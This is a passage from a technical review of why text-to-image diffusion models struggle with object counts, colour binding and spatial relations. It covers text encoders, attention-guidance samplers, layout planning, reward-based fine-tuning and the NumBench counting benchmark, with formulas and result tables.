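To test this, Jeong and colleagues added objects to the other two tasks, for a total of up to ten. With 10,000 pictures, accuracy for colours and relations also fell, though less than for counting. Crowding explains some of the difficulty, but apparently not all.

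Counting also got worse during training. When trained on 10,000 pictures, the U-Net mostly drew the correct number of spheres after 2,000 steps, but by 20,000 steps it usually drew too few. The pictures remained sharp and the training error kept falling. Models with 40 million and 200 million parameters showed the same drop in accuracy at intermediate dataset sizes. The internal codes for different numbers became harder to tell apart, but replacing them with codes from a separately trained network did not fix the miscounting.

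Independent draws with the correct marginals would produce too many objects about as often as too few, unless independently placed spheres overlap and merge. This bias towards low numbers therefore fits better with a model that gradually loses the correct object count while it continues to improve other features of the picture.

### What the grid changed

Counting improved greatly at all data sizes when Jeong and colleagues restricted the spheres to ten cells arranged in a circle. The same was true for more realistic pictures of cars against varied backgrounds, generated from text prompts by a model of about 200 million parameters. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 99.2% with 10,000 training pictures, and from 87.2% to 99.8% with 100,000.

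Jeong and colleagues attribute the improvement to simpler layouts. But the grid also removed the dependency between cells. One sphere always went in the first cell, two went in the first and second, and so on. Unlike in the original scenes, the requested number therefore determined exactly where the spheres went, so a generator that filled each cell independently would always have drawn the right count.

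The factorisation hypothesis predicts this result, but so does the simpler explanation that the grid leaves fewer arrangements to learn. Letting five spheres occupy any five of the ten cells would help distinguish between the two explanations. Positions would still be restricted, but whether one cell held a sphere would again depend on the others. If counting remained accurate, that dependency could not have been the main obstacle. The location labels in Bradley's CLEVR experiments had a similar effect to the grid, since they also determined the count by specifying where the objects should go.

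### Earlier experiments with simple pictures

Before MOSAIC, studies of missing combinations mostly used pictures of a single object. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used pictures of one shape that varied in three properties: circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small. The model trained on four of the eight combinations, chosen so that changing one property at a time was enough to get from one to the next, and then had to generate the other four.

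The model learned the training combinations first, then those that differed from a training combination in one property, and finally the small blue triangle, which differed in two. Success with the triangle came suddenly, at around the fortieth pass through the data. The model had learned shapes and sizes early but colours late. Okawa and colleagues measured success by multiplying the probabilities that shape, colour and size were each correct, so one weak skill was enough to keep the score low.

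They describe the effect with a simple formula. If a model has a probability p of learning each skill at every step and never forgets it, the chance that it has learned all n skills after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 10%, the model has a 65% chance of having learned one particular skill after 10 steps and an 88% chance after 20. For all three skills, the chance is 28% after 10 steps and 68% after 20. The formula assumes that the model learns the skills independently. As with the calculation for GenEval 2, independent success on separate skills does not show whether the distribution over pixels factorises.

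Okawa and colleagues also chose training combinations so that one label value appeared only with small triangles. When they asked the model for that value with a circle, it still drew a small triangle. Further training on a missing combination did not reliably separate the properties, and sometimes overwrote what the model had already learned. Gaudi and colleagues later measured the same kind of unwanted link with coloured digits.

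In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activity of diffusion models trained on images of a blurred spot at different horizontal and vertical positions. A model that learned each pair of positions separately would need about N² examples for N positions in each direction, while one that learned the two directions independently might need only about 2N. The internal activity for horizontal position was mostly separate from that for vertical position. Even different horizontal positions had nearly separate codes, as if they were unrelated categories instead of neighbouring points on a line.

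The researchers then used 32-pixel-wide pictures of two crossing stripes and left out every crossing with a coordinate between 13 and 19. When asked for one of these crossings, the model usually placed the stripe with the familiar coordinate correctly but not the one in the gap. After the researchers added pictures of single stripes at every position, the model placed both correctly. But when trained only on single stripes, it drew just one of the two. Liang and colleagues conclude that a model needs to see the full range of each property and at least a few examples of the properties combined.

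A factorised internal code of this kind helps the model because the network can reuse what it has learned about one direction at every value of the other. Later layers combine the two codes, so the finished picture can still be coherent. Evidence of factorisation inside a network therefore does not show that the network generates parts of a picture independently.

### Withheld pairs with several objects

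Jeong and colleagues argue that these successes came on an easier problem than composition in real scenes. The earlier pictures contained a single object, and continuous values such as shades of colour gave the models dense coverage of the possible combinations. MOSAIC uses several objects and discrete categories, and it varies how many pairs are missing.

The design follows Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), who found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that the variety of combinations in training, not the amount of data alone, helps vision models recognise new combinations. More combinations pushed the models towards internal representations in which the contributions of the concepts add up. They also proved that such representations allow perfect generalisation from a few combinations. CoInD's penalty imposes a similar additive structure on scores.

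For MOSAIC, Jeong and colleagues paired ten colours with ten values of another property: a second object's colour, a count or an angle. They withheld 0, 10, 30, 50 or 80 of the 100 pairs, but every individual value still appeared in training. With half the pairs withheld, for example, training images showed two to six red spheres but never just one or more than six. In the relation task, they showed red spheres above and to the left of the brown one but never below and to the right.

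Accuracy on the withheld pairs fell as more pairs were withheld. Larger training sets helped but did not stop the decline, and longer training made no further difference. Accuracy was highest for colour pairs, followed by counts with colours, and fell most steeply for relations with colours. When half the pairs were withheld, wrong colours were usually similar to the correct ones and wrong counts were usually off by one, but errors in angle were scattered. The model may not have learned angle as a separate property, or it may have tied each colour to the angles it appeared with in training. In the second case, the errors would look scattered when grouped by angle alone because those angles differ between colours.

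Relations were easy to learn when the training data contained every pair and hardest when pairs were missing. GenEval 2 combines objects and relations mostly at random, so many of its scenes are probably rare or absent in training data. Missing combinations could explain much of large generators' trouble with positions, even though small models learn the relations themselves easily.

The grid did not solve the problem of generating withheld pairs. It made counts and angles moderately more accurate, but once about half the pairs were missing, colours became less accurate and the overall result was about the same. Better codes for the conditions, from either CLIP or a separately trained network, helped the U-Net only a little and the transformer more noticeably, but did not prevent the decline in either case.

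More data of the same kind also had a limited effect in Soiffer and colleagues' experiments with bell curves. For two factorised concepts and an unfamiliar target, the error of separately trained models fell from 1.18 with 100 training samples to 0.76 with 10,000, compared with 0.12 for exact scores. The additional samples came from the same distributions, so few of them fell in the region where the model had to generate.

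Two models with the same gaps in their training data can differ in how well they generate the missing combinations, depending on their design and training objective. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) compares types of image compression, generative model and conditioning, and emphasises the importance of continuous training objectives.

### Everyday objects and Stable Diffusion 3

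Jeong and colleagues repeated the test with everyday objects, including dogs, couches and laptops, which varied in size and could partly hide one another. The model again had to draw pairs that never appeared together in training. It drew familiar pairs well, but it did worse on new pairs as more were withheld, often drawing only one of the two objects. A generator that handled each object independently should have had less trouble with new pairs, so the omissions suggest that the model had learned which objects appear together.

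They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 captioned pictures showing object counts and spatial relations against realistic backgrounds. Training error fell on both tasks. Accuracy rose for relations but fell for counts, and this held across different fine-tuning settings. The test prompts were the same as the training captions, so new combinations cannot explain the drop in counting accuracy.

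In both the small models and Stable Diffusion 3, training on correctly labelled pictures made counting worse while the training error fell. If a lack of examples were the whole problem, adding examples should have helped. The comparison is not exact, because the small models had counted almost perfectly with 2,000 pictures that they could copy, whereas Stable Diffusion 3 had already been trained on a vast dataset and changed only through a small add-on to its weights.

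## How relations in the prompt reach the image

Jeong and colleagues' experiments used simple labels, but ordinary generators receive sentences. These generators may misplace objects because the text encoder loses the relations between words before image generation starts. There is good evidence that this happens in CLIP, the encoder of the early Stable Diffusion models. In newer systems, the encoder usually passes on enough information to place two objects correctly, and more of the errors come from how the denoiser uses that information.

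### From words to image tokens

Given the prompt "a red cube left of a blue sphere", the text encoder starts with a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. The encoder's attention layers then mix these vectors, so the vector for "cube" can include some information about "red" and "left of".

The denoiser divides the noisy latent into small patches and turns each patch into an image token. In a cross-attention layer, every image token i produces a query qᵢ, and every text token j produces a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, all of them vectors. The layer compares the query with each key and adds a weighted average of the values to the image token:

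weightᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

change to image token i = Σⱼ weightᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query vector. Each layer has several units called heads, which make such comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. The model repeats all of this at every denoising step. Image tokens also exchange information with one another, which is how the cube's position can affect the sphere's.

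The sum over text tokens doesn't depend on their order, so unless the vectors encode each word's position, "a blue sphere left of a red cube" gives the denoiser exactly the same input as any other ordering of those words. Even when word order is preserved, colour binding can fail if the image tokens where the cube is forming respond to "blue" as strongly as to "red". The spatial relation is harder still, because "left of" requires the sphere to go on the left and the cube on the right.

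These faults should produce different errors from those of a factorised distribution. A generator that received the words without their order could still draw one cube and one sphere every time, but it would often swap their colours or sides. Suppose instead that a factorised generator receives the relation "cube left of sphere", and that the picture has three columns. If the cube and sphere are equally likely to occupy columns 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, the cube is in column 1 two thirds of the time, the sphere is in column 3 two thirds of the time, and each is otherwise in column 2. Independent draws from these marginals put both objects in column 2 in one picture out of nine and place them correctly in the other eight.

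If two objects can be anywhere along a line, drawing each position independently from its own correct distribution gets "left of" right 83% of the time. FLUX.1 dev got only 37.0% of positions right in GenEval 2. Missing objects and harder prepositions account for part of the gap, but a generator whose only fault was independent placement should have done much better. The individual positions must often be wrong too, which suggests that the denoiser never received the relation or processed it incorrectly.

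### What text encoders preserve

CLIP learned by matching whole captions to images, a task that seldom depends on word order. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the original 2021 CLIP paper noted CLIP's resemblance to a "bag of words", a list of words without their order. In later tests, CLIP was largely insensitive to word order and relations.

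Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, measured the loss by changing one colour or one relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath". They trained a simple classifier to recognise the colour or relation from CLIP's summary vector for the original captions, then tested it on the edited ones. Its accuracy minus chance was 0.31 for colours, almost as high as the 0.33 for word counts. For relations it was 0.07, compared with 0.37 for word counts. Another classifier could tell "cat on mat" from "mat on cat" only 57.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

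Image generators mostly use each token's vector, so tests on the summary vector overstate how much information they lose. The same kind of classifier scored 0.93 out of a possible 0.94 on the vectors for the relation word's own tokens. CLIP's output therefore preserves the word "beneath", but this test does not show whether the token vectors also indicate which object is underneath.

CLIP also cuts off prompts after 77 tokens. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) tested the effect of this limit on long descriptions that a language model wrote for Stable Diffusion XL. Cutting the descriptions off at about 77 tokens left 272 of 286 images byte-for-byte unchanged. Moving a sentence about an object's colour behind 71 words of filler reduced the share of images with that colour from 67% to 20%, roughly the same as when the description left the colour out.

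In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained the same image network on the same 46 million captioned pictures, changing only the encoder. GPT-4o scored how well each generated picture matched its prompt, from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the settings. T5 is an older language model than Mistral and Gemma.

| Encoder | Attributes | Spatial relations | Counting |
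|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.529 |
| T5-XXL | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.677 |
| Mistral-7B, last layer | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.576 |
| Mistral-7B, average of all layers | 0.774 | 0.780 | 0.699 |
| Gemma 2 variant, average of all layers | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.745 |

A newer language model did no better than T5 when the denoiser received only the language model's last layer, as was usual, but it did better than T5 when all its layers were averaged. Switching from CLIP to the best encoder raised the spatial and attribute scores by about 0.17 each. If CLIP's main fault were losing relations in particular, the spatial score should have risen more than the attribute score. CLIP is also less than a tenth the size of the other encoders in the table, which could explain a general improvement.

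Spingarn and colleagues tested how much current generators depend on the encoder's processing of context. They replaced each word's vector with the average of that word's vectors from unrelated sentences where it appeared at the same position. The averaged vector encodes the word and its position but nothing about the other words in the prompt. The table gives GenEval scores in percent.

| Model | Text vectors | Positions | Attribute binding | Counts |
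|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | full | 27.8 | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | word and place only | 23.8 | 49.8 | 53.2 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | full | 31.6 | 54.8 | 67.9 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | word and place only | 36.3 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | full | 62.4 | 66.8 | 83.5 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | word and place only | 55.8 | 49.5 | 80.5 |

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 lost little or nothing when context was removed, so their denoisers can use word order to determine which object is red and which is on the left. Missing information is unlikely to explain their low position scores, because the words and their order fully specify the request. FLUX.2 Klein, whose encoder is a language model, depends more on context. Without context, its success rate at drawing two named objects fell from 92.7% to 58.9%.

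The older Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL failed almost completely with the simplified vectors. They may rely on the encoder to combine the words or be unable to handle unfamiliar input.

### Two circuits for "left of"

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) traced how a relation gets from the text to the picture. They trained small diffusion transformers on 10,000 pictures, each showing a red shape and a blue shape on a grey background. The captions, such as "red square is to the lower left of blue triangle", covered eight relations in several phrasings and omitted each colour word half the time.

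Some models encoded the prompt with T5 or CLIP. Others assigned every token a fixed random vector, which contained no meaning or context, and some of these also marked the token's position. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest model of each kind. The last column shows the effect of adding "the" before the second object, a wording that did not appear in training.

| Text encoding | Colours on the right shapes | Correct relation | Correct relation with "the" added |
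|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with positions | 85.5 | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| Random vectors without positions | 41.5 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| T5 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 49.8 |
| CLIP | 77.2 | 75.9 | 78.2 |

Random vectors with positions worked at least as well as the pretrained encoders, so the denoiser can learn to interpret relations by itself. Without positions, the model still drew the right shapes in 86% of pictures. If it assigned colours to those shapes at random, accuracy would fall to 43%, and if it also placed the objects at random, to 21%. The measured figures were close to both, so the model had apparently learned to draw coherent pairs of objects and chose at random only what the input didn't specify.

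With random vectors and positions, the relation passes through two attention heads in sequence. The head in layer 2 connects image tokens to the relation word from the first denoising step, when the image is still pure noise. Its queries depend on each image token's position. For "above", the match between query and key is strongest at the top of the image and weakens steadily towards the bottom. The head tags the image tokens where the first object should appear. A head in layer 4 then connects the tagged tokens to the word for that object's shape, mostly between the fourth and eighth of 14 steps.

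Wang, Fan and Pan confirmed these roles by intervening in the network. When they blocked the first head's access to the relation word, relation accuracy fell from 67% to 33% in that test, while blocking other heads had almost no effect. Blocking the second head's access to the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Adding the first head's output directly to the position codes of image tokens was enough to make the layer 4 head connect the tagged places to the word "square".

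In the model with T5, by contrast, hiding the relation word from the denoiser barely changed the pictures, but hiding the word for the second shape lowered shape, binding and relation accuracy by 50%. T5's attention layers had already copied the relation into that word's vector. The researchers estimated which part of the vector represented each relation, then subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours.

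Storing the relation and the shape in the same vector makes this model fragile. Adding "the" to the prompt changed the second shape's vector in a way that resembled a change of relation. The shapes and colours remained correct, but the first object was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second in a picture 128 pixels wide, even though the prompts covered all eight relations equally.

Wang, Fan and Pan suggest that better encoders may therefore help more than better denoisers. Their CLIP model weakens this conclusion, because it also took the relation mainly from the second shape word, yet adding "the" did not reduce its accuracy. Large generators are also trained on far more varied wording than these models were. The researchers examined one pretrained generator, PixArt-Sigma, but it had some success with only eight of 30 object pairs. For "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the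 spatial information was in the relation words, with some in the nouns.

The circuit for random vectors also suggests why a relation may need little coordination between objects. It assigns the first object to a part of the canvas, so an image can satisfy "above" if one object goes high and the other low, without either's placement depending on the other's exact position. In the three-column example, this method produced the correct relation most of the time. It does not work for producing an exact count of objects at free positions.

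### Correcting attention while the image forms

If the image tokens respond to the wrong words, a sampler can try to correct them. Attend-and-Excite, a method from 2023, strengthens the attention to whichever noun the picture is neglecting most. Before a denoising step, it calculates a loss from the attention maps and changes the latent to reduce it:

corrected latent = latent − step size × gradient of the loss

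SynGen, also from 2023, uses a grammatical parse to align each adjective's attention map with its noun's. Predicated Diffusion (2024) turns the prompt into logical statements, such as "a pixel is blue if and only if it belongs to the banana", and penalises attention maps that violate them.

*CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) extends this to positions and numbers. Its parser uses Combinatory Categorial Grammar, in which each word's category determines what the word combines with. For example, an adjective combines with a noun on its right to form a larger noun phrase. The parse therefore shows which adjective, number or relation belongs to which noun.

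For "a chicken on the right of a suitcase", the method finds the centre of each noun's attention map. Let d be the distance by which the chicken's centre lies to the right of the suitcase's, and e the vertical distance between them, both as fractions of the image size. The loss is

max(0, 0.25 − d) + max(0, |e| − |d|) + overlap of the two maps

The loss falls to zero when the chicken is at least a quarter of the image width to the right, the horizontal distance is at least as large as the vertical distance, and the attention maps do not overlap. For "three refrigerators", another loss picks three separate peaks in the attention map and pulls the attention towards them.

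Yamaki and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP as its text encoder, and Sana, a diffusion transformer that uses Gemma 2. The table shows each model's automatic scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 300 prompts per category from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts with several objects.

| Method | Stable Diffusion: colour | Position | Number | Sana: colour | Position | Number |
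|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| SynGen | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Predicated Diffusion | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| CCG Diffusion | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Earlier methods greatly improved colours but barely improved positions. When Yamaki and colleagues removed the position loss, the position score fell by 0.177 on Stable Diffusion and 0.122 on Sana, to the level of Predicated Diffusion. Removing the number loss lowered the number score by only 0.013 on Stable Diffusion and 0.005 on Sana, and the drop on Sana could be due to chance. One attention peak may produce two objects or none, so three peaks do not guarantee three refrigerators.

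The position result shows that both denoisers can often place objects correctly when a loss guides the placement. Sana needed this guidance despite its stronger encoder. The result does not show whether the original errors came from misreading the relation or from placing the objects independently, because the loss corrects both. It moves each object to its proper side and makes each object's correction depend on the other's position.

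Another experiment in the same paper shows the effect of language-model encoders. The researchers took ambiguous prompts, such as "The boy looks at the girl with a telescope", and rewrote them to allow only one of their two meanings. The two rewritten versions contain nearly the same words in a different order. Without the rewriting, the share of correct pictures fell by 18 percentage points on Sana, which uses a language-model encoder. It fell by 4 points on Stable Diffusion, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

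Such corrections more than double the generation time. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) also warns that guidance during sampling may not be enough for complex prompts with many objects.

### Planning the layout first

A language model can also decide where everything goes before drawing starts. Call its plan z, for example a list of boxes with a description of the object in each. If the image model draws each part xᵢ independently once it has the plan, the probability of the whole picture is

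p(x) = Σ_z p(z) × ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | z)

Once a plan is chosen, the parts are independent, but they can still depend on one another across all pictures, as with the shared latent variable in masked diffusion. In the three-column example, the planner picks one of the three valid arrangements, each with probability 1/3. The plan fixes the columns of both the cube and the sphere, so drawing them independently makes no mistakes, and a cube in column 2 always comes with a sphere in column 3. A plan could therefore repair a factorised generator if the plan is right and the image model follows it. It would not by itself coordinate details missing from the plan, such as shadows or reflections.

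GoT-R1 writes a plan, which is a list of objects and boxes, before it generates image tokens. In *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured separately how often the plans matched the prompt and how often the images matched the plan. About 94% of the images showed the relation in the plan, but only about 80% of the plans matched the prompt. The planner put objects in the correct order 98% of the time for "left" and 55% for "right", even when the two phrasings described the same layout. It tended to place the first object it mentioned at the upper left.

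On 300 spatial prompts, GoT-R1 got 75.0% of relations right when it used its own planned boxes. Moving those boxes into the correct order with some space between them raised this to 85.7%, and entirely new plans with large, well-separated boxes raised it to 88.3%. Correct plans brought no significant gain if their boxes overlapped as much as those in the model's own plans. When the boxes contradicted the accompanying text, the model sometimes duplicated or fused objects, in one case producing a cross between a man and a giraffe. GoT-R1 is autoregressive, so these results concern planning in general rather than diffusion.

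Plans written only in words are much less effective. Xu and colleagues wrote 20 plans that specified an object's colour, a count and a left-right relation, none of which the user's prompt mentioned. With BAGEL, stating the colour in the plan raised the share of pictures that matched it by 58 percentage points, compared with 17 points for the count and 2 for the relation. Putting the same sentences directly into the prompt worked only slightly better. The model drew exactly two objects 43% of the time when asked to, compared with 18% when the text gave no number.

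Rewriting the prompt nearly doubled FLUX.1 dev's score on GenEval 2, but it is limited by how well the image model responds to the words in the new prompt. A language model can work out what the picture should contain, but if the image model does not respond to "two", a longer description containing "two" helps little. Boxes avoid this difficulty because they specify positions directly.

*When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?* (Han and Zhang, 2026) tested bounding boxes on Qwen-Image with 192 two-object prompts. An adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, restricted each object's description to its own region of the image. An image counted as a success only if it showed the right objects in the right direction from each other, with a gap of at least 5% of the image's width or height.

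| Input | Right objects and direction | Also a sufficient gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, text only | 187 | 152 |
| Adapter, text only | 186 | 166 |
| Adapter, boxes from a language model | 172 | 169 |
| Adapter, boxes from a fixed rule | 190 | 190 |

Qwen-Image got the objects and direction right in 97% of these pictures without any plan, so a general inability to interpret relations cannot explain why it got only 60.2% of positions right in GenEval 2. Longer prompts and stranger combinations are more likely reasons. The fixed boxes mainly added space between objects already in the right order. The language model's boxes also improved spacing, but they caused more missing or malformed objects.

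Boxes can also make the model less responsive to the text. In a test on another 288 prompts, Han and Zhang added a sentence requesting the minimum gap, which raised success by 37 percentage points without boxes but by only 7 points when the boxes were close together. Most pictures with close boxes already had the correct objects and direction, so the added sentence could have raised success much more.

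They also trained 18 pairs of small models with equal computation. In each pair, one model planned positions first and the other worked directly from the text. The planning models matched the intended layout slightly less well, averaging an overlap of 0.722 against 0.738. When given the correct positions and sizes, they reached 0.752. Good plans therefore helped, but errors in the predicted plans outweighed the benefit.

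A system can also check its image against the prompt after generating it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a planner to revisit and edit earlier attempts. It scored 90.3 for counting on GenEval 2, using an average of 2.62 image-model calls per prompt.

### Training with rewards for composition

Developers can also train the generator to get relations right. Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, generates a group of pictures for the same prompt, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. The strength of the adjustment depends on

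advantage = (picture's score − group average) / group standard deviation

*Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, after training with Flow-GRPO, scored 99% for positions, 95% for counts and 95% overall on the original GenEval. This is strong evidence that the encoder had not lost the relation, because the training adjusts the denoiser, which could not learn to follow "left of" if its input were the same for "right of". The paper's own model, which generates a picture in four steps instead of 40, scored 94% overall, so simple scenes with a few objects do not require many sampling steps.

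Models that score well on GenEval may not do as well on harder prompts. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that GenEval is an unreliable reward when objects hide one another, and that models trained on it generalise poorly to long descriptions. The paper trains a separate model to score spatial relations, and using those scores as rewards improved FLUX.1 dev and Qwen-Image. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) trains its scoring model on contrasting pairs of examples. The gains from this model on GenEval carried over to T2I-CompBench, and its advantage over other reward models was largest for spatial relations and numbers.

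*CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) rewards each requirement separately, so a picture with the right objects in the wrong places gets credit only for the objects. A vision-language model scores every requirement and identifies the part of the picture its judgement depends on. Training then adjusts the denoiser mainly in those regions. It also concentrates on the early steps, because the main layout was already visible after about 21% of denoising in FLUX.2 dev and 14% in an updated Qwen-Image.

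Yu and Lu's method can calculate a separate probability for every patch because the noise in each step is independent across patches, even though the denoiser itself is not factorised. On the hardest GenEval 2 prompts, the method improved the two models 1.9 to 3.1 times as much as Flow-GRPO did with a single score per picture.

Rewarding the correct relation penalises a misplaced object, even when the mistake barely changes the average pixel error that ordinary training reduces. Yu and Lu used only 2,048 generated pictures to train each model, which suggests that the models could already represent many of these scenes and needed a stronger training signal to draw them reliably.

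## Why exact object counts are hard

Training with rewards raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's counting accuracy on GenEval to 95%, but that benchmark has no prompts for more than four objects. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained with Flow-GRPO. They gave it prompts for one to ten objects, and people counted the results. The model was right 95% of the time for four objects, 44% for five and 2.5% for seven. The table gives the percentage of pictures with exactly the right number of objects for this model and three others.

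| Requested number | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 92.5 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 12.5 |
| FLUX.1 pro | 95 | 76.3 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO | 100 | 95 | 43.8 | 30 | 7.5 | 5 |
| SimpleAR | 21.3 | 5 | 3.8 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

SimpleAR, an autoregressive model, averaged only 9% accuracy over all ten numbers. Exact sampling is therefore not enough to produce correct counts, though SimpleAR is too small for this result to show that diffusion models count better.

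### A constraint on the whole picture

An exact count constrains the entire image, whereas "left of" involves two objects and leaves many acceptable positions for both. No region can satisfy a count of seven apples alone, because an eighth apple anywhere in the image would make the count wrong.

One region gives only weak evidence about another. In the ten-cell row, knowing that one cell was full lowered the chance that any other was full from 50% to 44%. With 50 objects in 100 cells, it would lower the chance only to 49.5%. The generator has to combine evidence from many regions to get the total right.

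Diffusion models can learn to produce exact counts. Wang, Finn and Liu's transformers easily learned to draw a fixed number of white cells in a 36-cell grid. But the number never changed, there was no prompt, and two white cells could not merge into one. A text-to-image generator must also match the number word in its prompt and keep the objects separate, and it could fail at either.

### NumBench

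*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, August 2026) tested counts up to 100, using 640,000 prompts that cover 1,600 object categories. The prompts are built from 160,000 requests, half for one category and half for two, with every number from 1 to 100 equally common. Each request has a free-form version and a version that asks for a grid, a scene or a random arrangement. Each version also has a second form with added words such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped".

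The researchers generated four images for every prompt with each of the four systems they could run themselves, more than ten million images in all. These were two ordinary generators, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.2 dev, and two counting methods, CountGen and Bounded Attention, which are described below. They tested Gemini, Sora, Midjourney, Grok and OpenAI's image generator on a balanced subset of 3,200 prompts. The OpenAI images date from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3, so they are weak evidence about OpenAI's current models.

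Three object detectors examine each image. Every detection above a threshold adds its confidence, a number between 0 and 1, to that detector's total, and the average of the three totals is the estimated count. For one category,

score = 1 − |estimated count − requested count| / requested count

with a minimum of zero. For two categories, the formula uses the average of their relative errors. If the prompt asks for three cats and two dogs and the picture has five cats, the total is right but the score is only 1/6. The confidence weighting also lowers the score of correct pictures. Ten objects that the detectors find with 80% confidence count as eight.

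The table shows the scores for prompts with one category.

| System | 1–25 objects | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.553 | 0.360 | 0.222 | 0.076 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 0.560 | 0.367 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.623 | 0.442 | 0.284 | 0.110 |
| CountGen | 0.692 | 0.485 | 0.311 | 0.129 |

The commercial systems' scores also fell as the number of objects rose. The best of them scored below 0.75 for up to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100. Even on 243 naturally worded prompts for fewer than ten objects, no system scored above 0.67.

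To check the detectors, three people counted the objects in 14,400 of the images. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.82 for up to 25 objects, 0.58 for 26 to 50 and 0.33 for 76 to 100. The correlation between detectors and people was above 0.80 in the two lower ranges but only about 0.40 in the highest. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore treat counts above 50 as a stress test. In that range, a low score may mean that the generator drew too few objects, or that the objects can't be counted reliably.

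### Objects that land in the same place

Wadhwa and colleagues propose a simple model of why counts fall short. Suppose a picture has M regions, each large enough for one recognisable object, and the generator places n objects independently and at random. Two objects in the same region merge into one. The first object always finds a free region, the second does so with probability 1 − 1/M, and so on, which gives

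P(no collision) = (1 − 1/M) × (1 − 2/M) × … × (1 − (n − 1)/M)

For ten objects in 50 regions, this is 0.38. The average loss is also easy to calculate. A given region stays empty with probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, so

average number of visible objects = M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ]

In the example, this is 9.15, so about 0.85 objects go missing on average. When the picture is fairly empty, the loss is close to the number of pairs of objects divided by M, so it grows roughly with the square of the count. Twenty objects in the same 50 regions lose 3.4 on average, about four times the loss for ten objects.

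Coordination reduces the loss. Let a share λ of the placements look for a free region and the rest remain random. If k regions are already full, the next object finds a free one with probability 1 − (1 − λ)k/M. The formula for visible objects then becomes

M/(1 − λ) × [1 − (1 − (1 − λ)/M)ⁿ]

With λ = 80%, the ten objects lose only about 0.18 on average, and with λ = 100% they lose none.

In another kind of factorised distribution, the generator places exactly the requested number of objects, unlike the sampler in the ten-cell example, but chooses each position independently of the others. *Learning to Generate Multiple Objects from Dense and Occluded Layouts* (Ngo, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in crowded scenes, where overlapping objects collapse into plausible-looking structures and can't be told apart.

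Regular arrangements helped, as the collision model predicts. Averaged over the nine systems, prompts for a grid scored 0.45, compared with 0.31 for scenes and 0.32 for random arrangements. But a grid may also make objects larger, simplify the background and make detection easier. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that their comparison cannot separate these effects.

### Comparing the explanations with the scores

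The table compares FLUX.2 dev's score with rough estimates for three imaginary generators, each with a different fault. In the first, each of many small regions has an independent chance of containing an object, and these chances make the average count correct. The second places the requested number of objects at random in 15 regions, so several can land in the same one. The third always draws 15 objects, whatever number is requested. The estimates assume perfect detectors and do not come from Wadhwa and colleagues.

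| Requested number | FLUX.2 dev | Independent regions | Collisions in 15 regions | Always 15 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 26–50 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 51–75 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 76–100 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

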